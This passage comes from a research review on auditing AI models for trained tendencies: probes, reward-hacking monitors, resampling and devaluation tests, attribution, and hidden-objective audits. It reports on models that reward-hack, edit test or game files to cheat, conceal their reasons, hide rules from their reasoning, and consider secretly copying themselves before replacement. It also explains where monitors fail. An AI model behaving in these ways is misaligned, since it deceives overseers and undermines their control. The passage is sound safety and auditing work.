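| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

A motivated response and an aligned one both end in B, and both may argue plausibly for it. To make the text less revealing, the researchers excluded responses to the expert and metadata hints if the trace contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained a non-linear probe to tell motivated responses from aligned ones, and gave the same task to GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the full trace and the answer.

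At the end of the trace, the probe outperformed the text monitor for all three models, though by a smaller margin for Llama-3.1-8B than for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Before the trace began, the probe did about as well as the monitor did with access to the whole trace. The early probe's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82 in a harder test that involved distinguishing motivated responses from a combined group of aligned and resistant ones.

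The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled responses to the same kind of question and hint, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. The result shows that the activations contained useful information, but a monitor trained on the same labels might have found more of that information in the text.

It is also unclear what the early probe was detecting. If a model would have answered correctly without the hint, its response can be aligned only when the hint is correct and motivated only when the hint is wrong. A probe that detected whether the hint was wrong would therefore distinguish many motivated responses from aligned ones, even if the model had not yet settled on an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the motivated reasoning.

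The word "motivated" may also be too harsh for some responses. A model that changes its answer because an expert disagrees could be treating the expert's opinion as evidence, which is often sensible. The model's fault is presenting the new answer in its trace as the product of independent reasoning.

A second kind of probe predicted which option was hinted. For Qwen3-8B with the expert's hint on one set of exam questions, the probe's accuracy at one layer was 99% at the start of the trace, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% at the end. Accuracy at the end was also high in runs where the model didn't choose the hinted option, so the final rise probably doesn't just reflect the answer the model was about to give. The model seems to represent the hinted option again as it approaches its answer, even when it chooses a different one.

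Because the hint supplied the preference, the experiment does not show whether reward training had made the models more willing to follow hints. To find out, researchers would need to ask the reference model the same questions.

### A reward-hacking score for each token

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to follow a trained tendency through the whole response. They used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families and trained several adapters for each. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained the "hack" adapter on examples of reward hacking, such as answers that exploit a scoring rule without doing the task, and the "control" adapter on ordinary instructions. They trained four others on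 mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples.

The researchers converted the activations at each token into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. They compressed these features into a shorter vector and, at each of the last four layers, trained a logistic classifier to estimate the probability of hacking at each token.

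The score for a response is the average of these probabilities over all its reasoning tokens and all four layers, and the monitor flags the response if the score reaches 0.5. The monitor can therefore miss a short burst of high probabilities. If 50 tokens in a 500-token trace have probabilities of 0.9 and the other 450 have probabilities of 0.2, the score is only 0.27.

The score changed differently in each model family. In Llama, it was high early in the trace and then fell. In Qwen, it rose sharply towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late for the adapters with 5% or 10% hacking examples and stayed steadier for those with a higher percentage. These patterns were similar whether the reasoning limit was 64 tokens or 512.

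The classifier's training labels recorded only which adapter had produced each activation, so every token from the hack adapter counted as hacking, even in any response that did the task honestly. The classifier could therefore score well by recognising which training a model had received. The differences that training leaves in activations can be easy to find, as the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) indicates. Because the classifier was not trained to recognise decisions, its scores don't establish that Llama decides to hack early and Qwen decides late.

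On that reading, the score should rise with the proportion of hacking examples in the training data, and it did. How it changes over time would then show where in a response the effects of training are most visible. That could depend on each family's writing style as much as on when it makes a choice.

Wilhelm and colleagues did compare the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgement of the finished answers. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flagged. For the adapters with 5% hacking examples, F1 was 0.76 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.91 for Falcon when the models answered without reasoning. This is some evidence that the score tracks behaviour. The results for the fully hack-trained adapters are less informative. If a share h of the answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything gets

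F1 = 2h / (1 + h)

With h = 0.82, that gives 0.90, which is what the monitor scored for Falcon's hack adapter.

A better test would use only one adapter. A researcher would label each response from the model trained on 10% hacking examples by whether the model hacked, then check whether the classifier's scores separate the two groups. Every response would come from the same weights, so the classifier could no longer succeed by recognising the training. If the scores separated the groups early in the trace, that would be evidence of an early leaning towards hacking.

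The origin of the tendency is less clear than the experiment's design suggests. The appendix names GRPO, a policy-gradient method, as the fine-tuning algorithm, but the main text describes fine-tuning on proportions of example data. The adapters may have learned the tendency mostly from rewards, mostly from the examples, or from both.

### Reasoning left over from training

Some of what a model writes in its reasoning trace may have no effect on its answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes after-the-fact justification to a gap in the usual reward, which depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the model used the trace to reach it. Training therefore reinforces sentences that had no effect on the answer when an attempt succeeds, just as it reinforces pointless tool calls.

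*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, generalizes this account and compares such text to vestigial organs, which remain after they stop being useful. Early in training, a line of reasoning may help the model reach the rewarded answer. Later, the model may learn to produce that answer directly from the prompt. The reasoning then brings no extra reward, but nothing pushes the model to drop it. The essay therefore recommends asking why traces like this one were associated with high reward during training, instead of assuming that they help the model now.

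Its main evidence is a loan-approval model from *Do models say what they learn?* by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct descriptions of loan applicants and asked it for an analysis followed by a recommendation. The training rewarded approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. Afterwards, the model followed this rule for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants but never gave nationality as a reason.

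Instead, it treated the same facts differently. Two applicants, one Canadian and one American, were 65-year-old administrators with the same income and a shortfall of $1,090 a year. The trace described the Canadian's shortfall as a minor concern and the loan as relatively small. It described the same loan for the American as a significant portion of income and the risk of default as relatively high.

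To test whether the model needed this reasoning, Arditi made it give a recommendation immediately. It still followed the rule for 73.6% of applicants, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for an analysis. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* takes this to mean that the trace is mostly unnecessary, and attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format. But half of the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would be right half the time. If the model either knew the answer or guessed at random, it knew the answer for about 47% of applicants with the original prompt and about 63% with the changed one.

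Another experiment on the same task gives a stronger reason to doubt that the trace was a leftover. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose traces did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, left the trace unchanged, and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all should have changed if the trace had no function. In a follow-up described in the comments on *do models say what they learn*, the model could continue reasoning from the end of the old trace, and 75% of the recommendations stayed the same. In at least one case, the model added a sentence that reversed its recommendation.

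The model therefore seems to reach its answer in two ways. It can apply the rule directly from the prompt, with moderate success, but when the prompt and the trace support different recommendations, it usually follows the trace. This isn't surprising, since a trace that ends by describing the risk of default as high has almost stated the recommendation. Nationality influences which facts the trace emphasises, and the trace determines most recommendations.

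A commenter on the essay describes what may be a better example of leftover text. They trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding it for getting more money and penalising it for writing about plans to lie. The model learned to inflate its claims while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and it kept inflating them when the commenter deleted that reasoning. This is an informal report of one experiment, but deleting the reasoning is the right kind of test for whether the output depends on it.

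Another commenter doubts that much leftover text would remain if training also penalised length. The essay's author agrees that such a penalty would probably remove the text, but warns that the penalty could also teach models to hide more information in fewer words.

Developers could instead change what they reward. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that take both images and text. Rewarding accuracy in training often lowered the share of responses in which the trace was correct and agreed with the answer. Rewarding correct answers only when a consistent trace supported them helped preserve that agreement. Checking for agreement would not have exposed the loan model, however, because its traces supported its recommendations.

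### Override, persistence and strengthening

Reasoning can weaken a trained tendency, leave it as it was or make it stronger. To tell which has happened, an auditor needs the rate of the behaviour with and without reasoning, in both the audited model and its reference model. Suppose the reference version of the song agent wrongly calls set_volume in 30% of cases without reasoning and 10% with it. Three differently trained versions might give these invented results:

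| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gap from reference, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency overridden | 60% | 12% | 30 → 2 points |
| Tendency unchanged | 60% | 40% | 30 → 30 points |
| Tendency strengthened | 60% | 75% | 30 → 65 points |

In the middle row, reasoning cuts wrong calls by 20 points in both the trained model and the reference model, so the part due to training is as large as before. An auditor who tested only the trained model would wrongly conclude that reasoning had partly corrected the habit.

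The evidence that reasoning can override a tendency comes mainly from work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning generally made models' final answers less sycophantic. In three open-source models, the leaning also shifted during the reasoning. In some responses, though, the models defended a sycophantic answer with one-sided arguments, faulty logic or calculation errors. Feng and colleagues note that training methods often make models more sycophantic, but comparing answers with and without reasoning can't show how much of the sycophancy came from training. It is also unclear how much training contributed to the behavior of Mendi and Bent's model, which spoke up far less often when it could reason first.

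The kind of task seems to matter. Feng and colleagues found more sycophancy on subjective tasks and when the pressure came from an authority. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments, models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and gave way much more often on common-sense questions. On an algebra problem, the model can work out an answer that may contradict the hint, whereas a common-sense question may leave room for reasonable arguments for several options.

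Howe and Carroll provide the clearest case of a trained tendency that survives reasoning. Their models were given the opposing principles, reasoned about them and still did what training had rewarded. But because the models always reasoned before answering, it isn't clear whether the reasoning left the tendency unchanged, weakened it slightly or strengthened it.

The loan model offers the best evidence that reasoning can strengthen a trained tendency. Its reference model had presumably learned no rule about Canadians and would have matched the trained rule about half of the time. The trained model exceeded that level by 24 to 31 percentage points without reasoning and by almost 50 with it. Some of this difference may arise because the model had always written a trace during training and had never had to answer immediately. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the experiment with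 frozen traces shows that the trace itself influenced the recommendation.

Wilhelm and colleagues also report strengthening in the Llama and Falcon adapters with 5% or 10% hacking examples, where the hacking score was higher when the model reasoned than when it answered directly. In Qwen the effect was weaker or reversed, and the control adapters' scores stayed low. They describe this evidence as correlational. It also depends on the same classifier, so the scores may have been higher only because reasoning produced more text in which the effects of training could appear.

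### Is a later choice more considered?

A longer reasoning trace gives a model more opportunity to notice a mistake, but also to build a case for it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared reasoning length with sycophantic answers in models that handle images and text, and found a weak correlation that was positive in some models and conditions and negative in others. An auditor therefore can't treat a long trace as a sign that the model examined its first inclination.

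The loan model shows that a late choice may depend on the reasoning and still not be a considered one. A different trace would usually have changed the recommendation, so the reasoning had influence. But a considered choice also requires that the model could plausibly have written that different trace for the same applicant. It seems the model almost never would have, since 99.5% of its recommendations followed the rule. That figure comes from the model's single most likely response to each applicant, so an auditor would have to resample the traces to be sure.

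Late choices are more likely to be considered ones when the model can't reach an answer without reasoning, as in a long calculation. Howe and Carroll didn't test any tasks like that, and they leave open whether motivated reasoning would be less common on them.

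## Behavioural tests that need no access to the model's internals

Many auditors can use a model only through an interface that takes a prompt and tools and returns outputs. The developers of leading closed models keep the weights private and usually show a summary of the reasoning trace rather than the full trace. Auditors of these models therefore can't use probes or steering, and often can't use forced answers, which require cutting the trace at a chosen sentence. They can still run the same task hundreds of times, rewind an agent to an earlier action, change the task's reward, or ask the same question in another way.

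### Resampling

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and ends up editing the tests instead. Its trace includes the sentence "It would be quicker to change the test file." To find out whether that sentence made a difference, an auditor who can see and restart the trace would do the following:

1. Save the prompt and everything the agent wrote or did.
2. Go back to the point just before the sentence, let the agent continue to the end of the task N times with ordinary random sampling, and record the share of runs that end in cheating.
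3. Do the same from the point just after the sentence.
4. Subtract the first share from the second.

In symbols, the importance of sentence k is

I_k = E[m | x, s₁ … s_k] − E[m | x, s₁ … s_(k−1)]

where x is the prompt, s₁ to s_k are the sentences so far, and m is 1 if the run ends in cheating and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the agent cheats in 10 of 50 continuations sampled from before the sentence (20%) and in 35 of 50 sampled from after it (70%). The sentence's importance is the difference between these rates, 0.5. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 0.09, so the 95% interval is about 0.33 to 0.67. With only ten continuations from each point and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.12 to 0.88.

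The 20% includes runs in which the agent wrote much the same sentence again. Suppose it did so in 10 of the 50 runs, and 7 of those ended in cheating. Then only 3 of the other 40 runs ended in cheating, or 7.5%, so it is more informative to compare 70% with 7.5%. This comparison also bears on whether the agent made a considered choice, because it could have reasoned in other ways, most of which led to an honest repair.

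To learn whether the tendency came from reward training, the auditor would have to resample the reference model from the same points. Reward training could have changed how often the model writes such a sentence, or how often it cheats after writing one. If the reference model writes the sentence in 2% of continuations but then cheats as often as the trained model does, the training mainly changed how often the model writes the sentence.

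*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) introduced this measure and applied it to single sentences of a reasoning trace. Closed models don't let users restart a half-written trace, so Gerson and Aditya resampled whole actions instead, in a two-week project at the AI safety training programme MATS. Each action is either a tool call and its result or a reply to the user, plus any reasoning that came before it.

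### Cheating at tic-tac-toe and chess

Gerson and Aditya had GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro play tic-tac-toe and chess against a computer opponent. The tic-tac-toe board was six by six, and a player needed four in a row to win. The agent could run commands on the machine that hosted the game, so it could cheat, for example by editing the file that stored the board. In tic-tac-toe, a win was worth 10 points and a draw or loss −1. The agent could also buy hints, each of which revealed the best next move.

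Before the official game, the agent had to read the game's code and play a practice game, which it lost. The researchers wanted every model to know about the possible exploits and to expect a hard opponent, so that differences in cheating would more likely reflect differences in motivation.

Without hints, the models cheated either almost always or almost never, which reveals little about what affects the choice. With hints available, the researchers could vary the price and measure

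hint runs / (hint runs + cheating runs)

In both games, this ratio fell roughly in a straight line as the point penalty for hints increased. With a penalty of 11 points, winning with one hint gives a score of −1, the same as losing, and all three models almost never requested one. GPT-5 was the most inclined to request hints and Gemini 3 Pro the most inclined to cheat, with o3 in between.

Gerson and Aditya describe this as a cost-benefit analysis. The result is evidence against a fixed habit of cheating that ignores the alternatives, but it doesn't identify which factors drove the models' choices. Cheating carried no point penalty, so a model that cared only about points should have cheated regardless of the penalty for the alternative. Gerson and Aditya raise this puzzle and suggest that some bias against cheating may have offset the desire for points, but they did not test the idea.

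Both o3 and GPT-5 also cheated more and bought more hints after losing the practice game than after winning it. When the researchers told the models the result instead of having them play, the difference mostly disappeared for o3 and shrank for GPT-5. An auditor who varies a fact by stating it in the prompt may therefore see a smaller effect than if the agent had learned the fact by acting.

#### Which actions mattered

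The researchers sampled 20 continuations before and after each action in four of o3's tic-tac-toe runs, two that ended in cheating and two that ended with a hint. In the runs that ended in cheating, the most influential action was an attempt to read the opponent's code. The attempt failed because the researchers had compiled the code into an unreadable form. o3 learned nothing useful from it, but cheating still became more likely afterwards. In the other two runs, going straight to the practice game made a hint more likely.

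The failed attempt may have mattered because of the reasoning that came with it. In one run, the reasoning summary included a wish to avoid hints in order to maximise the score. Resampling whole actions can't separate the effect of such reasoning from the effect of the command.

GPT-5 showed no comparable pattern. In one run, the action with the largest effect was loading the hint program directly to avoid the charge, but GPT-5 did not repeat this in any of 20 new attempts from the same point, so a high importance score can come from a single unusual sample. In another test, GPT-5 cheated in 43 of 200 runs started from the same point after a lost practice game. In at least ten of those 43, the summary of its reasoning included ethical concerns about cheating before the official game began.

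Gerson and Aditya call their findings preliminary and make no claims about what the models were thinking. Each point on their price curves rests on 20 runs. The summaries may omit or distort the models' reasoning, and the points system may have made the models behave unusually.

### Making the result worthless

Psychologists who study animals have a test for habits that also relies on behaviour alone. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they ate it, so that they no longer wanted it. When the rats later had access to the lever again, but pressing delivered no food, they pressed less than rats that still wanted the food. Since no food arrived during the test, they could not have learned from new experience that pressing led to food they no longer wanted, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with the food's lower value.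 Adams (1982) found that after much more training, rats kept pressing even when they no longer wanted the food.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same distinction between goal-directed behaviour, where actions are chosen for their outcomes, and habitual behaviour, which is relatively insensitive to the value of those outcomes. The test has been less successful with people, and researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the effect of extra training in them.

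For the coding agent, the outcome to devalue is a passing test score. The auditor would run the same tasks with a notice that the test suite is out of date and nobody will use its results. The notice should not forbid tampering, since the agent might stop because it was told to. It should not mention that a person will read the code, since the agent might stop to avoid detection. During the run, the agent should get no feedback on whether tampering is rewarded, just as the rats got no food. The auditor could also run the tasks with an irrelevant notice of similar length to measure how much any added text changes behaviour.

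Two agents might give these invented rates of tampering:

| Agent | No notice | Irrelevant notice | Score no longer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit-like | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Goal-directed | 60% | 58% | 8% |

The two agents look the same until the score loses its value. If the reference model rarely tampers, reward training probably caused the tendency to tamper in both agents, but as a habit in one and as something closer to the pursuit of a score in the other.

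#### Experiments that come close

A short search found no published study that applies this test to a language model and calls it outcome devaluation, but three experiments resemble it.

When Gerson and Aditya charge 11 points for a hint, the hint is worthless, but three weaker models (o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS) often kept buying hints. This looks like a habit, but the models may have failed to work out that a hint could no longer help. Arghal and colleagues warn more generally that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

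*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies models that must reach a target number by arithmetic but can also rewrite the program that checks their answer. One prompt includes a warning that any attempt to bypass the check will invalidate the solution. This removes the value of tampering, but the prompt also forbids it, so a fall in tampering could reflect obedience to that rule.

The closest test is the promise-breaking test that Højmark and colleagues ran on checkpoints of o3 after fine-tuning them to hold different beliefs about the grader. The late checkpoint usually broke its promise even before that fine-tuning. Training it to believe that the grader rewards task completion barely changed the rate, while training it to believe that the grader rewards honesty made broken promises rare. On this task, at least, the late checkpoint behaved more like the goal-directed agent in the table. The method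 requires permission to fine-tune the model, which outside auditors often lack.

#### Does the agent believe the notice?

Højmark and colleagues made that effort because a model may not believe what it reads in a prompt. An agent that has gone through thousands of tasks in which the tests counted has some reason to doubt a notice saying that the current tests don't. If it doubts the notice and keeps tampering, the tampering will look like habit even though the agent is pursuing the score as deliberately as before. A capable model may also recognise the notice as part of an evaluation. When the researchers stated a grader's preference openly, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as an evaluation and wrote the code in the user's preferred style.

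Animal researchers deal with a similar problem by offering the devalued food separately and checking that the animal refuses it. The auditor could likewise give the agent, under the same notice, a harmless but laborious way to raise its test score. If the agent uses it, the notice probably hasn't worked. Asking the agent whether the score counts is a weaker check, because the agent can repeat the notice without acting on it.

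The test also depends on devaluing the outcome the agent is pursuing. Experimenters know that a hungry rat presses for food, but a coding agent might tamper because it assumes the user wants to see every test pass. It would then keep tampering after the score stopped counting, and this would not show that the behaviour was habitual.

A fall in tampering can also mislead. In another *Countdown-Code* experiment, the researchers trained two Qwen models with a sentence in the prompt that described the loophole, then removed the sentence for testing. Cheating almost disappeared, because the models had learned to cheat when that cue was present. If an auditor's notice replaces or obscures such a cue, the agent may stop tampering for that reason, rather than because of what the score is worth.

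### Changing the reasoning budget and the question

Many interfaces let the user choose how much a model reasons before it answers. If the song agent makes fewer wrong calls at higher settings, reasoning may be correcting an early inclination, or the model may work in a different mode when it answers at once. Testing intermediate settings helps a little to distinguish these explanations. A steady decline in wrong calls fits gradual correction, while a sudden drop once any reasoning is allowed fits a change of mode, though neither pattern is conclusive.

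Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning on simplified medical cases. The model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability p that the patient was ill. The researchers then looked for the costs that would best explain its decisions. The expected costs of the three actions are

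diagnose: (1 − p) · c_FP
rule out: p · c_FN
defer: c_defer

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a missed illness and c_defer the cost of putting off the decision. If these were 1, 5 and 0.5, for example, and p were 0.2, the expected costs would be 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5, so the model should defer.

The fitted costs accounted for 82% of GPT-5's decisions at minimal reasoning and 75% at high reasoning, so more reasoning seemed to make the model slightly less consistent. When the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the order reversed, with 87% at minimal reasoning and 100% at high. Without a stated probability, some models also deferred almost every time in some cases, and a rule that always predicts the same action easily fits that behaviour. A difference between reasoning budgets may therefore hold for only one version of the prompt.

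Adding a probability to the prompt also changed the preferences that the models' decisions implied. The models deferred less, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. If the added number was the model's own estimate, the prompt contained no new evidence about the patient.

#### Picking and pricing

In experiments published in 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often picked a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one, but then set a higher selling price on the long shot. Recent language models can show the same reversal, and more reasoning makes it less common but doesn't eliminate it.

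To look for something similar in the song agent, an auditor could ask it to act in some runs, and in others to score both options out of 100. Suppose it picks the tool call in a share a = 0.7 of the first group but scores the call above the apology in only b = 0.4 of the second. If the auditor pairs the runs at random, the two rankings disagree in

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54

of pairs. That figure overstates the conflict. An agent with a = b = 0.5 would disagree with itself in half of all pairs through random variation alone. A better measure is |a − b|, here 0.3, which is the least disagreement that any pairing of the runs could produce.

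A gap like this could come from a habit that affects the agent's choices but not its assessments. It could also arise because asking for scores makes the agent attend to different features of the options. If the reference model had a gap of only 0.05 on the same prompts, reward training would be the more likely cause of the rest of the agent's gap.

### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest behavioural test to run is a questionnaire, in which the auditor describes a situation and asks the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers poorly predict how an agent built on the same model will behave.

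Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between answering a questionnaire and working as an agent: the inputs, the available outputs, the interaction with an environment and the internal processing. In one of their examples, a questionnaire describes in a few paragraphs how a model learns that its developer will replace it tomorrow, then asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to notice the same fact in one email among lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy, and nobody would offer it a yes-or-no choice about copying itself. Using a questionnaire also means assuming that a model can predict its own behaviour and will report it accurately. They call their case preliminary and the question an open empirical one.

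Asking the song agent what it would do could fail to reveal a habit of calling tools. Almost any model would answer no if asked whether it would change the volume when a user wants a song it can't play. That answer shows which action the model identifies as right, but the habit may have no effect until the agent has a tool to use and a request to handle.

Yamin and colleagues' results support the argument. They asked each model what costs it would assign to the different errors, then checked whether those costs explained its decisions. GPT-5's stated costs matched 24% of its decisions at minimal reasoning and 58% at high reasoning, well below the figures for costs the researchers had fitted to the decisions themselves. Fitting gives those costs an advantage, but 24% is still below the one-third expected if the model chose among three actions at random.

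A test of revealed preferences looks at what a model chooses instead of what it reports about itself. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the chosen one. The models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not welcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which means that a model choosing between two questions that differed only in this respect would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time. A questionnaire about honesty could easily miss this, because a model can avoid an awkward question without saying anything false.

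The researchers argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences they found. Comparisons with reference models would test that more directly. It is also unclear whether having to do the task affects which one a model chooses, because the model still names its choice in the first line of its response, much as it would in a questionnaire.

#### The best reply

Stated preferences sometimes predict choices. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. They then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms of letters to read and answer. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

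When free to explore, Claude Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters in the room matching its stated interests and about 2 in each of the other rooms. Claude Sonnet 4 read 9.8 in its matching room and 2 to 3 elsewhere. Opus 4 still read most in its preferred room when entry cost ten times as much as for the room of criticism. What these models said about their interests therefore helped predict their later choices.

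However, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose its stated interests about as often as expected by chance. When the researchers paid the models coins to enter rooms, with the most coins for the room of criticism, Sonnet 4 read 4.6 letters there and 2.5 on its stated interests. Opus 4 still slightly preferred its own topics (3.6 letters against 3.3). Of the two models whose choices had matched their stated interests, one stopped doing so when offered coins with no stated use.

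*Technical Report* (2025), which evaluates how agents drift from their assigned goals, offers further support. When the researchers asked agents about their goals at the end of a simulation, the answers generally matched what the agents had done. But an agent that reports after acting can draw on the record of its actions, which is easier than predicting them.

On this evidence, a questionnaire can suggest which preferences to test, but its answers are least reliable when a reward competes with the stated preference. That is the most important case for an auditor looking for a trained tendency.

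### The same choices from different processes

Even a complete record of an agent's choices can fit more than one account of how it makes them. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, a 2022 preprint, shows this for the devaluation test. It simulates an animal that plans every action but sorts its experiences into separate contexts. The animal learns in one context that the food has become unpleasant but doesn't apply this in the context where it presses the lever. It keeps pressing, as an animal with a habit would, although it has no habits. An AI agent could likewise treat a notice that scores are now worthless as relevant only to some other kind of task, and keep planning its tampering.

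The goal-directed result is open to a similar objection. An agent might stop tampering because it works out that the score has no value, or because training taught it to write ordinary code whenever a prompt mentions outdated tests. The auditor could reword the notice in ways the agent is unlikely to have seen. If tampering still falls, a simple learned rule becomes less plausible, but a broader one could produce the same result. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which describes observable behaviour and not the mechanism behind it.

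Repeating a whole task also doesn't show when an agent decides to cheat. Suppose two coding agents each cheat in 20% of runs. One decides within its first few words of reasoning, while the other remains undecided until it reads the test file halfway through. Repeating the whole task gives 20% for both. Resampling each run from just before the agent opens the file would distinguish them, because continuations of any one of the first agent's runs would almost always cheat or almost never cheat, while continuations of the second agent's runs would still be mixed. If both agents do all their reasoning in one hidden trace before they act, an outside auditor has no such point to restart from.

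## Tracing decisions in deployed agents

Many agents act over dozens of steps, so the cause of an action can lie far back in the run. Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel and a customer-service agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The agent's latest reasoning might mention only the customer's satisfaction, while the main influence was a stored note that past refunds had earned high ratings. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that auditors should look for the causes of actions even when nothing has visibly failed. The refund might please the customer, so a search for errors would miss it.

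### Assigning an action to earlier steps

Agentic attribution scores each earlier step by how much it raised the probability of the action. Qian and colleagues divide the record of a run into components C₁, C₂ and so on. Each is a single message, memory, tool result or piece of the agent's own reasoning. They show the model the record one component at a time and compute the log-probability it gives to the final action, a:

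ψᵢ = ln p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ)

The score for component i is its gain, gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁. For the refund agent, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Component added | Probability of refund | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's question | 0.02 | – |
| Memory of highly rated refunds | 0.30 | 2.71 |
| Parcel-tracking result | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning in favour of a refund | 0.90 | 0.92 |

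The memory has the largest gain, so the auditor next scores the sentences within it. For a sentence s, the method adds two quantities:

Drop = ln p(a | context) − ln p(a | context without s)

Hold = ln p(a | s) − ln p(a | context)

The term ln p(a | context) cancels in the sum, leaving ln p(a | s) − ln p(a | context without s). A sentence s therefore scores highly if the action a is likely given s alone and unlikely given the rest of the context.

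The researchers tried this on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The step with the largest gain was an earlier message in which the user described how an expensive laptop had paid for itself. In another run, an agent leaked a private address after reading an email that contained malicious instructions, and the method picked out those instructions.

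To check the sentence scores, the researchers asked five people to mark the sentences they thought had contributed to each action, and kept only those that all five marked. The top-scoring sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a simpler method that only removes sentences. But this measures agreement with human readers, and the sentence that looks most like a reason may not be the one that influenced the model. A stronger test would delete the high-scoring step and resample the rest of the run.

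A large gain shows where the agent's preference shifted, which may be well before it made a decision. In the example, the memory had the largest gain, but the agent probably still would not have issued a refund at that point. Similarly, a step that raises the probability of a refund from 0.001 to 0.01 has a gain of 2.30, more than the reasoning that raised it from 0.36 to 0.90, although a refund is still very unlikely afterwards. If two tool results contain the same fact, the first will usually account for most of the gain.

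A trained tendency is in the model's weights, so it never appears as a component. The auditor could detect such a tendency by running the same record through the reference model. If the memory raises the probability of a refund to 0.30 in the audited agent but only to 0.03 in the reference model, training has made the agent more responsive to notes about ratings.

### A model with a hidden objective

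Attribution starts from a known action, but an auditor may only suspect that something is wrong with a model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked others to find what was wrong with it.

Anthropic researchers first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited some of the other five. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is the model's belief that reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high scores from reward models. At first it readily admitted this, so they trained it to conceal its reasons.

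Four teams investigated without knowing how the model had been trained. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open-ended period, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

Three of the four teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The teams' methods ranged from ordinary conversation to sparse autoencoders. When auditors asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10. When they wrote the start of its reply to look like private notes, it sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid mentioning reward models. In the fastest investigation, one researcher found the training documents about reward-model errors in 90 minutes. A team that had found these documents could read the full list of errors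 or ask the model for it.

The fastest team found the documents by giving the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looking at which autoencoder features became active. An ordinary text search for the same sentence worked equally well, so the features may not have revealed hidden knowledge. A different test gave better evidence about the model's choices. While the model wrote an omelette recipe with chocolate, the active features included some for reward-model errors. Searching the training data for the recipe found only other recipes. The researchers then switched the features on and off and found that they were a cause of the added chocolate.

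Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. It also notes that a real model's faults may not trace back to any small set of documents in its training data.

### Turning activations into text and back

An auditor searching for an objective without the training data needs a way to read activations without already knowing what to look for. A probe can detect only what a researcher has trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces written descriptions of activations.

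A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the audited model. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, h, and writes a description, z. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces a vector, ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

E‖h − ĥ‖²

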